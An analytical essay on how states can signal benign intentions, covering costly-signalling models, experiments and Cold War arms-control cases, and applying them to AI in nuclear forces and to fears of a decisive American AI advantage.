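In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use far superior AI to threaten their survival. A fixed expense would not convince them, because an aggressive America would match any amount that a restrained one was willing to pay. The aggressive America would gain more from avoiding a preventive attack, since it would go on to dominate its rivals.

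Kydd's solution is to use cooperation as the signal. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains that benign and hostile states suffer equally if a rival exploits their cooperation, but only a hostile state also gives something up when it passes over a chance to exploit the rival. A hostile state therefore loses more from the same act of restraint, such as cutting offensive forces or declining an easy opportunity to expand.

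In the model, two states play the game twice. The first round is a smaller version of the second, with every payoff multiplied by a number called α. Each state sees what the other did in the first round before choosing again. With the original payoffs and *p* = 0.4, the benign state reasons as follows:

- Cooperating in the first round gains it 1 if the rival is benign and loses it 2 if the rival is hostile. That is an average loss of 0.8, multiplied by α.
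- In return, it has a 0.4 chance of mutual cooperation in the second round, worth 2 more than mutual defection. That is an average gain of 0.8.
- So it will take the risk if α is no more than 1.

A hostile state that poses as benign loses 1 against a benign rival, because it passes up the chance to exploit it, and 2 against a hostile one. Its average loss is 1.6 times α. It stands to gain the same 0.8 in the second round, when it can betray a rival that now trusts it, so posing is worthwhile only if α is below 0.5.

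If the first round is at least half as important as the second, but no more important, benign states cooperate and hostile states don't, so each side learns whether the other is benign or hostile. If the first-round stakes are smaller, hostile states sometimes cooperate to appear benign. If they are larger, benign states are too afraid to cooperate. When the first-round stakes are low and trust is already high, all states cooperate at first, so their cooperation doesn't show which are benign, and the hostile states strike in the second round.

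Kydd proved that a workable range of stakes exists "no matter how mistrustful" the two sides are at the outset. Offensive realists think that in practice the conditions are almost never right, because a step will be either too dangerous for a benign state or too easy for a hostile one. Kydd's proof counters the claim that separation is impossible, but the range can be very narrow. At *p* = 0.1 it runs only from about 0.105 to 0.118. At *p* = 0.4, lowering *S* to −4, as in the AI example, shrinks it from 0.5–1 to 0.20–0.25. A government with only a rough idea of its rival's payoffs could easily choose stakes outside such a narrow range.

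Yoder and Haynes also argue that Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic result does not undermine Kydd's, because it considers only cheap talk. That is a fair point, but Acharya and Ramsay's states fail to cooperate even though they are already sure of each other's good faith. It is unclear whether a costly act would break their chain of doubts.

The model implies that an easy confidence-building measure, such as giving notice of missile tests, isn't good evidence of a state's intentions, because a hostile state can take it while giving up almost nothing.

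### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can also make a signal costly in other ways. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts them into four kinds by when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon had described two of the four, tying hands and sunk costs, in 1997. The examples below apply each kind to AI and nuclear weapons.

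| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise, written into law, that people will decide on nuclear use |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a centre to test AI for missile warning |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Employing enough officers, year after year, to check every AI-generated warning by hand |
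| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Keeping valuable AI chips in a third country that may seize them after an attack |

Tying hands looks well suited to reassurance because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its promise, but it is hard to make the penalty large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, which would matter less to a state that had just disarmed its main rival.

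The United States could limit its own freedom to attack by giving Congress more say over the use of force, but the wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill with that aim covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons could be over much sooner and might not involve any service members.

Sunk and instalment costs have the weakness described earlier, since a hostile state pays the same as a benign one. A centre for testing warning software, for example, would be just as useful to a government planning an attack. Patell and Guest add that an expense reveals little if the state would have taken it on anyway, as with research to make AI models follow their specifications. With instalments, a rival can at least watch whether the payments continue. But the state can stop paying, so Quek expects receivers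 to discount the signal.

The standard example of a signal with reducible costs is a threat. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now and suffers less if war comes, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Quek counts President Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantánamo in Cuba in October 1962 as a signal of this kind. To reassure a rival, a state must instead spend money that it gets back by not attacking.

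Patell and Guest propose that a state show its benign intentions through a form of escrow. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive state might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to hit two targets at once. It is also unclear how many chips would be enough, because AI could make the gains from attacking enormous. Patell and Guest consider the idea far outside current policy.

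A more modest example is investment in more interpretable models. A 2023 study of costly signals in AI from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists this as a reducible cost. In a warning system, a state might recover the investment through fewer false alarms. But a hostile state also wants to avoid false alarms, so the investment would be evidence that a government fears accidental war, not that it has given up ambitions against its neighbours.

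Quek tested all four kinds in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over territory. The country had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
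|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, signals with a low cost were no more credible than signals with no cost. High sunk costs and tied hands clearly helped, but the difference between high-cost and no-cost instalments was too small to rule out chance. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both low and high levels. It would be rash to apply these figures directly to nuclear reassurance, because the participants were judging threats and the experimenter told them exactly what each signal cost, which a rival government would have to estimate. A sunk cost can support a threat because a determined state has more to gain from being believed than a bluffer has, but in reassurance the hostile state often has more to gain.

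A state could also try to remove its own option to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could build a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. They see a partial precedent in the electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But those locks restrain individuals and leave the government as free to attack as before.

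### How people respond to signals

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory at Purdue University. Their 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played the two-round game for money over 18 sessions and produced 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired the players at random and made each of them benign or hostile by assigning different payoffs. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting the other player, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. A hostile player earned $1 for exploiting the other player and 67 cents for mutual cooperation, with the other two payoffs unchanged.

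Players knew their own type and the chance that the other player was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. With these payoffs, the trust threshold for the second round is one half. The first-round stakes ranged from one fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. Between rounds, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Of the players who cooperated in the first round, fewer than 60% were benign at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% were at the highest. Players became more trusting after seeing cooperation at higher stakes. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

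But benign pairs cooperated far less than the model predicted. It predicted that they would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The highest observed rate was just over 40% for all levels of trust combined, and 54% under high trust. When initial trust was low, benign pairs still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes. Signals reduced the security dilemma in this experiment but did not come close to removing it.

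Unwarranted pessimism seems to be part of the reason. Benign players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating was the better choice. In one high-trust condition, defecting gave them an expected 65 cents instead of 91. Players who defected also learned less from the signals. After seeing the other player cooperate, they raised their estimated probability that the other player was benign by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for players who had cooperated. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst, which makes cooperation riskier for everyone else.

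The direction of the laboratory results is probably a better guide to how governments would behave than the exact percentages. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, which makes the low rates more worrying, but they concede that policymakers may be more rational than students. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 162 paired experimental treatments, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that scholars tend to exaggerate how differently elites and ordinary citizens make decisions.

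Leaders also rarely interpret signals alone, and discussion may not help. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues report a large experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less when new information arrived. The experiment was about resolve, but if groups are equally slow to revise their views of intentions, a reassuring signal would change a cabinet's views less than it should under Bayes' rule.

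Time pressure may make matters worse. In several studies, including a time-pressure experiment and an analysis of American officials' Cold War texts, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuitive thinking favours standing firm and retaliating, while careful thought favours diplomacy. Officials who receive a signal during a missile alert would judge it intuitively.

Asking people to see things from a rival's point of view, as is commonly suggested, can shift their policy preferences towards escalation. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports that this often happened in parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. The experiments also found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that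 perspective-taking carries risks as a remedy for misperception.

People who imagine how threatening their own country looks to a rival may conclude that the rival is about to act out of fear. The surveys measured public opinion, not officials' judgement, but they give reason to doubt that empathy can replace evidence.

### Three attempts at reassurance

Kydd's model leaves open whether real states can find a step of the right size. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that they usually can't when the step involves military forces, because a state that disarms enough to prove its motives often leaves itself vulnerable. In his view, a state can reveal its motives safely only if defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. Defensive realists had hoped that revealing motives would be easier if the weapons differed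 and defence had the advantage. Montgomery argues that in that case every state, including the greedy ones, will buy defensive weapons, so buying them proves nothing and a state would have to make very large concessions to stand out.

The first of his three cases is the naval race between Britain and Germany. In 1906 a new Liberal government in London dropped one of the four large warships planned for that year, hoping to encourage arms talks, but Germany kept building. Britain remained far ahead at sea, so a government that wanted to dominate Germany could have made the same cut. A cut deep enough to reassure Berlin would have put Britain's shipping lanes at risk.

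The second is Nikita Khrushchev's reduction of the Soviet army. In January 1960 he announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, about a third of the total, and said in the same speech that nuclear missiles had more than made up for the lost firepower. A hostile state that was replacing soldiers with missiles would have made the cut too, so *m*, as defined above, was high. Khrushchev suspended the reductions in 1961, during the crisis over Berlin.

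Mikhail Gorbachev went much further. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 he promised to cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, and to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Those divisions were among the forces the Soviet Union would have needed for a surprise invasion of Western Europe. Giving them up would have been a much greater sacrifice for an aggressive Soviet government than for one with no plans to invade, and a signal of benign intentions needs that difference.

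Gorbachev could risk the troop cuts and withdrawal partly because he still had thousands of nuclear warheads, which could have deterred an attack on Soviet territory even if the West had taken advantage of the withdrawal. He was also reforming the Soviet Union at home, which gave further evidence of his intentions, so it is hard to say how much the military concessions achieved by themselves.

Nuclear rivals would find Gorbachev's success harder to repeat with AI. Conventional tank divisions are visible and suited to seizing territory, but software that tracks submarines could help a navy protect its own submarines or hunt its rival's, so it fits Montgomery's favourable case poorly. A state whose retaliatory force is in doubt also lacks the security that Gorbachev's remaining warheads gave him.

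### When a signal fails in public

A failed signal could make later attempts at reassurance harder, as well as being wasted. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model of this possibility, two groups meet repeatedly, and each is permanently either "normal" or "bad" in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense. In every period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The older member remembers only whether the opponent it met when young seemed to fight, and this memory is wrong with probability ε. Before the two act, the older member can give up some of its payoff to send a private message of reassurance.

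Normal members send the message only after an alarming experience, and even then only sometimes. Bad members also send it, just often enough to leave the listener at the trust threshold, undecided whether to cooperate. If the message requires too great a sacrifice, nobody sends it, and the more the sender distrusts the other group, the less it is willing to sacrifice.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that private messages make conflict between normal groups less likely to begin but don't shorten a conflict that has begun. The conflict ends only when somebody mistakes an attack for restraint. If the chance of that error is ε in each period, this takes 1/ε periods on average, or ten periods when the chance is 10%.

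The first conclusion is less general than it looks. When sending a message requires a fairly small sacrifice, the normal sender in the model sends it and then fights anyway, so the outcome still counts as conflict. A listener who understood this seems to have little reason to hold back. The case for private reassurance is more convincing when the sacrifice is larger, because the sender then keeps the peace after sending the message.

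The results change if there is any chance that a message will leak, because a leak lets everyone see whether the attempt succeeded. After one public success, both groups may cooperate forever, which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call a peace trap. One public failure may instead lead to a conflict trap, in which the groups distrust each other forever even if both are normal. Both outcomes are possible under the same conditions, so the model cannot predict which will occur. The outcome depends on how later generations choose to interpret the public record, and real governments can revise their interpretations more easily than the groups in the model can.

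The practical advice is to make reassuring offers in private unless there is good reason to expect the public on both sides to respond well to a success. This has some historical support, as Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite a study of documents from the Berlin crisis which found that elites often considered private statements more credible than public ones. However, the advice conflicts with tying hands, because a government loses very little by breaking a promise that only its rival has heard. A government that wants to reassure a rival about AI in its nuclear forces may therefore do better to explore an offer privately and announce it only once the other side has shown it will respond.

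## How the requirement fails: deceit, mixed aims, change and many parties

While Mikhail Gorbachev was withdrawing tank divisions from Eastern Europe, his government was running a large biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty it had signed. He knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders. The withdrawals were nonetheless sincere, which shows that a rival can pass a fair test of its intentions on one subject while cheating on another.

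### Signing in order to cheat

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stocks over 1971 and 1972. Britain had also given up such weapons and proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then helped to draft the text. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

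The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making biological agents in anticipation of a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of the order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had proof-tested 13 agents.

The members had no right to inspect one another's laboratories, so they had to rely on each other's word. A state that intended to cheat risked very little by signing and could expect its rivals to stay disarmed, so the Soviet signature was poor evidence that the Soviet Union would comply.

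In 1989 the director of one of the main Soviet laboratories defected to Britain and described the work. American and British officials then pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to give outsiders access to its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks on how to do so until they collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

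Fear may have played a part in the decision, though hostile intent is the obvious explanation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that Soviet distrust of Nixon's announcement was an important influence. Soviet officials who toured a former American weapons facility in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still working on biological weapons.

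American agencies had encouraged this belief. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed Soviet intelligence false messages about a covert American programme, and the White House learned of this only in early 1971. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the messages did not affect the decision to cheat. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had ended. Fear is therefore probably a better explanation of why scientists were willing to do the work than of why their superiors ordered it.

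It is also unclear who in Moscow was knowingly deceiving others. The Politburo left most military matters to the General Staff, and very few officials were cleared to know about biological weapons. Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Some of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record may well have believed what they said.

The Soviet Union's other famous violation went differently because the Soviets could not hide it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences so that neither superpower would feel safe enough to attack. Each side could build large early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outward, since a radar deep inland could also guide interceptors. The Soviet Union nevertheless began building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500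 miles of its own territory.

For years Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In December 1986 one of them, Vitaly Katayev, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty, in an internal note that the National Security Archive has published. Shevardnadze admitted this publicly in October 1989. According to *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times report, he implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders. Katayev's note makes that excuse less convincing for the last three years of denials.

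In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts to argue that the radar was an ordinary early-warning radar built on an illegal site. American hardliners had taken it as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose somewhere cheaper and made up a cover story. Insiders have some reason to prefer this innocent explanation, but Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state the same thing in private.

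Catching a rival in a lie therefore doesn't settle what the rival wants or what to do next. In the summer of 1988 Colin Powell, then national security adviser, told President Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that his advisers were split over whether to declare the radar a "material breach" of the treaty. Soviet officials had a countercharge, and their internal paper *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* pointed to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

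Moscow eventually agreed to tear the station down, which Krepon says removed an important obstacle to a treaty on strategic weapons. This fits an analysis in War on the Rocks, which found that people often misunderstand the effects of violations and that arms control is possible even in tense times. The best reply to the argument from deceit is that outsiders could see one violation more easily than the other. The United States could complain about the radar years before anyone in Moscow admitted the violation, whereas the full story of the laboratories depended on defectors. AI software in a warning centre is much more like the laboratories, because outsiders can't easily see it.

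### Using an agreement for something else

A party can also keep to most of an agreement while using it for a purpose the others didn't intend. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, which 24 countries signed in 1992, members may fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory. By October 2019 they had made about 1,500 flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). A member could use photographs from these flights both to check that no army is massing at a border and to locate power stations.

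The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, made this complaint when he announced in May 2020 that the United States would withdraw. He said Moscow "appears" to use the imagery to support a doctrine of targeting critical infrastructure with precision-guided weapons. He also objected to Russian restrictions on the flights, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres and refused an American and Canadian request in September 2019.

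According to the Arms Control Association, members of Congress, former officials and American allies replied that this reasoning was tendentious and ignored the treaty's continuing benefits. Pompeo's use of the word "appears" also leaves considerable room for doubt. Even if the allegation was true, the flights may have added little to what Russian planners already knew, because Russia has its own reconnaissance satellites. Any assessment should weigh the extra harm a rival could do with the pictures against what everyone else learned from their own flights.

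A state can also use talks to slow a rival down. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times editorial, linked an unusual tour that Soviet officials gave of the radar site to their hope of preserving the ABM Treaty, which would hold back American research on space-based missile defence. The Soviet Union could have wanted to slow that research because it feared for its own deterrent, and arms control normally deals with limits of this kind, so the motive doesn't make the treaty a trick.

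China has long made the same accusation against the superpowers. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a treaty limiting nuclear tests while it was still developing its first weapon. When China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. To Beijing, it looked as if the superpowers had proposed a ban once they had finished testing, though Washington could sincerely regard the ban as a contribution to peace.

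### Profiting from the fear of nuclear war

A state may want very much to avoid nuclear war and still want its rivals to worry about one. Thomas Schelling illustrated this with two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But if one edges towards the cliff, the chance of an accident rises, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and strategists call the practice brinkmanship.

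A state that practises brinkmanship meets the weak version of the benign-intentions requirement, because it doesn't want an accident. But it is a poor partner in reassurance. Its bargaining power comes from the rival's fear, so a measure that calms the rival reduces that power.

After fighting broke out on the Chinese-Soviet border in 1969, Soviet officials began asking foreigners how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. In April 1970 two senior officials told Americans that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's arsenal, even if that meant using nuclear weapons. Zilinskas thinks such threats probably led China to reduce its border provocations and agree to talks. More recently, Vladimir Putin and other Russian officials have threatened nuclear use over the war in Ukraine.

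Scholars disagree about whether this kind of pressure works. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. They argue that nuclear threats made for offensive purposes aren't believable, because carrying them out would do the attacker too much harm. Matthew Kroenig and others think brinkmanship can succeed, particularly for the side with the stronger arsenal.

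AI could make such threats more believable. A leader may back down, but a machine that launches automatically when an enemy crosses a line does so without weighing the consequences. Leaders can therefore commit to a threat in advance by handing the decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested the idea on a sample of British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. All participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO against helping. The researchers randomly varied whether the warning was vague, explicitly threatened nuclear use, or threatened nuclear use through an automated system.

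Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. All three samples also gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that left the decision to people, though the results were inconsistent. Automated threats also backfired to some extent. Compared with vague threats, they made members of the public see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to support military spending and less willing to support nuclear disarmament. Members of the public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely under an automated threat than under a human-controlled one, but the MPs did not.

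Participants in an experiment can assume that the machine exists. A real government would have to decide whether the threatening state had switched the machine on, and couldn't easily check. The inconsistent results also suggest that automation adds much less than making the threat explicit. The study gives a reason to think some leader might want to automate a launch, but Schwartz and Horowitz are clear that states shouldn't do it.

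Even successful coercion can cause problems later. The Soviet threats of 1969 may have brought China into negotiations, but they are also part of the experience that makes Beijing reluctant to discuss nuclear risks today.

### Secrecy without hostile intent

China has for decades told outsiders little about its nuclear forces and has shown little interest in measures such as advance notice of missile launches. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu Riqiang (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that these habits come from China's history as the weaker party. A rival could easily take them instead as evidence of bad intentions.

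The Cold War superpowers each feared that the other was about to strike first, so they prioritized reducing the risk of a war neither wanted. China mainly feared being unable to strike back. Its leaders decided in January 1955 to build nuclear weapons, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War, and the country faced further threats in two crises over Taiwan and then from the Soviet Union in 1969. It came to see arms control largely as a tool stronger states used to hold it back. Wu's 2025 journal article *Keeping Pace with the Times* describes a Chinese tradition of putting military capability ahead of reassurance and maintaining a high level of secrecy.

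Secrecy makes sense for a small arsenal. A state with a few dozen missiles may be able to keep enough of them safe only if the enemy doesn't know how many there are or where they are. A benign state in this position has nearly as much reason to hide its missiles as a hostile one, so hiding them is poor evidence of a state's intentions.

Secrecy is poor evidence of hostility in a weak state, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is benign at 0.4. If 80% of weak benign states and 90% of hostile ones would be secretive, learning that the rival is secretive lowers that chance only to 0.37. If the rival is strong enough to have little need for secrecy, so that only 30% of benign states like it would hide while the hostile figure stays at 90%, the chance falls to 0.18. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why secrecy becomes more suspicious as a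 state grows stronger.

This matters because China is growing stronger. Wu cites estimates that its stockpile rose from around 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and satellite images show 320 new missile silos. He accepts that the old tradition needs to change and wants Beijing to put more weight on reducing risks. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will see this as a shared interest until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. American missile defences and weapons for attacking nuclear forces still worry them. Whether they are right to worry depends on more than the number of warheads. AI that found mobile launchers more reliably could make them less confident that enough of the 600 would survive.

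Wu's explanation covers some kinds of secrecy better than others. Concealing a mobile launcher's location helps it survive, but refusing to give notice of a test launch does nothing to protect the missiles that aren't being tested. That refusal has to be explained by the other half of his account, the belief that arms control is a political weapon. He thinks pressure strengthens this belief, and points out that the first Trump administration's attempt in 2020 to shame China into negotiations failed. An article on the Chinese perspective published by the Arms Control Association (2026) opens with a similar grievance, that the United States "never took Chinese concerns seriously".

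Official Chinese statements are consistent with Wu's history, but they can't confirm the benign reading because a hostile China would publish the same words. In a November 2025 white paper, Beijing said that nuclear threats had "compelled" it to develop the bomb. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (2025) connects this passage to the tradition Wu describes. The white paper, as China Daily printed it, also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

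He advises Washington to accept mutual vulnerability with China and show restraint in both offensive and defensive weapons. American policy has been moving the other way, with plans for the "Golden Dome" missile defence system and discussion of deploying more warheads to target the new silos. Supporters of these plans could reply that restraint would reward China for a rapid build-up it hasn't explained. This is the old disagreement between the spiral and deterrence models, and neither side has the evidence to settle it because China is so secretive.

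### When intentions change

The 1987 treaty under which the Soviet Union gave up its intermediate-range missiles did not last. According to the Obama and Trump administrations, Russia later deployed ground-launched cruise missiles with a prohibited range. In 2019 the United States announced its withdrawal, and Russia followed. Krepon suspects that Russian generals, like their Soviet predecessors, had always resented Gorbachev's concessions and wanted the missiles back, and that Putin agreed with them. He calls this speculative. If he is right, Gorbachev's sincerity in 1987 offered no protection against his successors.

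Patell and Guest consider an extreme case of the same difficulty, in which the United States develops AI so far ahead of everyone else's that it could get its way on any issue indefinitely. They call this a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could then "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, not least because the United States would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to an acceptable level. But a rival might start a war to prevent the United States from gaining this advantage, even if it merely feared that this could happen.

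Two problems make an American promise of restraint hard to believe in these circumstances. Patell and Guest call one of them the power-shift problem. A country's behavior while others can punish it is little evidence of what it would do once they couldn't. Penalties that seem heavy now would also be small compared with the gains from domination. In their model, a penalty for breaking a promise restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as those gains. AI could make this harder to achieve, since it might increase what a government could win by force and make the government so rich that it would hardly notice a fine.

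Jervis warned that leaders and their aims change. The type-shift problem is a sharper version of this warning, in which a government may come to want domination once domination is within reach. In standard signalling models, including Kydd's, a benign state is assumed to stay benign. Patell and Guest drop this assumption and let a restrained government turn aggressive with probability *p* before it gains its advantage.

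Suppose that a preventive war would cost the rival *c* and that being trampled would cost it *V*. If the rival attacks now, it loses *c* for certain. If it waits, it loses *V* with probability *p*, or *pV* on average. It will therefore wait only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

For example, if being trampled is five times as bad as a preventive war, the rival will tolerate up to a 20% chance of being trampled. If the chance of a turn for the worse were 5% a year, the total would be about 19% after four years and 23% after five. Even with perfect proof that the present American government is restrained, the rival could therefore accept a four-year wait but not a five-year one.

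Patell and Guest propose several steps the United States could take soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave, and publish the process for changing them. It could end the waivers that keep some of the most secret weapons programmes from all but a few members of Congress. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and tighten the rules that let a president delay telling Congress about covert action. Regular diplomacy would especially help with the type-shift problem, since each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence. Patell and Guest expect none of these steps to be enough alone, and warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are on the way.

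Foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option to attack, would go much further because they would bind later governments too. One form would ensure that American AI systems lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing radically new weapons. Another would leave the abilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them, even on their operator's orders. If rivals were confident in such a guarantee, neither problem would matter any more. Patell and Guest list four obstacles to it:

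- **Control.** Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse forbidden requests reliably.
- **Checking.** Rivals would have to believe that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can also remove its trained refusals cheaply.
- **By-products.** An AI that does only peaceful research may still produce technology with military uses, and preventing this could mean giving up a great deal of useful science.
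- **Successors.** A safe system might help to build an unsafe one. Preventing that for every later generation would be even harder than controlling the first, and the same technique could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

Limiting weapons might be easier than limiting AI in general, but even weapons built to fire only in response to aggression could be deceived. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, or an enemy might disguise a real one to keep them locked. A simpler constraint would disable a missile if it entered certain airspace, since the missile would only need to determine its location. In either case, the restricted weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or rivals would worry about the rest.

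Another idea is automatic degradation, in which evidence of an American first strike would trigger the loss of something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. An enemy could inflict this loss on the United States by forging the evidence, so it is hard to imagine a government accepting the arrangement.

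Their best answer to the pessimist is that rivals are uncertain about much more than American intentions. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to trample others. The danger is the product of the probabilities of these three things. If they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the danger is 0.15, below the 0.20 that the rival in the example would tolerate. If AI progress raises the first two probabilities to 0.7, the danger rises to 0.29 and the rival has a reason to attack. Measures of restraint then only have to lower the third from 0.6 to 0.4 to bring the danger just under 0.20. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs the restraint to last only that long.

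This makes modest signals more useful than the extreme case suggests. But it also makes the American promise matter most when the technology looks most likely to work, which is when the power-shift problem is worst.

### When there are many parties

So far the argument has concerned two states, but nine have nuclear weapons. Suppose that each is benign with probability 0.9 and that the chances are independent. The probability that all of them are benign is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each state, which gives 0.81 for two states, 0.73 for three and 0.39 for nine. To get all nine above the two-thirds trust threshold from the earlier example, the chance for each would have to be about 0.96. (A government that is sure of its own intentions can leave itself out, but that only raises the figure for nine to 0.43.)

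However, each government's willingness to cooperate is probably not independent of the others', because they react to one another and to much the same events. Wu expects that Moscow would probably deploy more warheads if Washington did so after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026. The United States was considering this partly because of China's build-up, and China worries about American missile defences. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into their command systems.

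Suppose that four years in five are calm and one is tense. Each state is benign with probability 0.98 in a calm year and 0.58 in a tense one, so the average is still 0.9.

| Number of states | All benign, if independent | In a calm year | In a tense year | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.007 | 0.67 |

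If states' intentions are correlated, all nine nuclear-armed states are more likely on average to be benign at once than multiplying their separate probabilities implies. But the failures are concentrated in tense years, when governments need reassurance most. A measure that depended on all nine being benign would therefore look fairly safe most of the time but be almost useless in a crisis.

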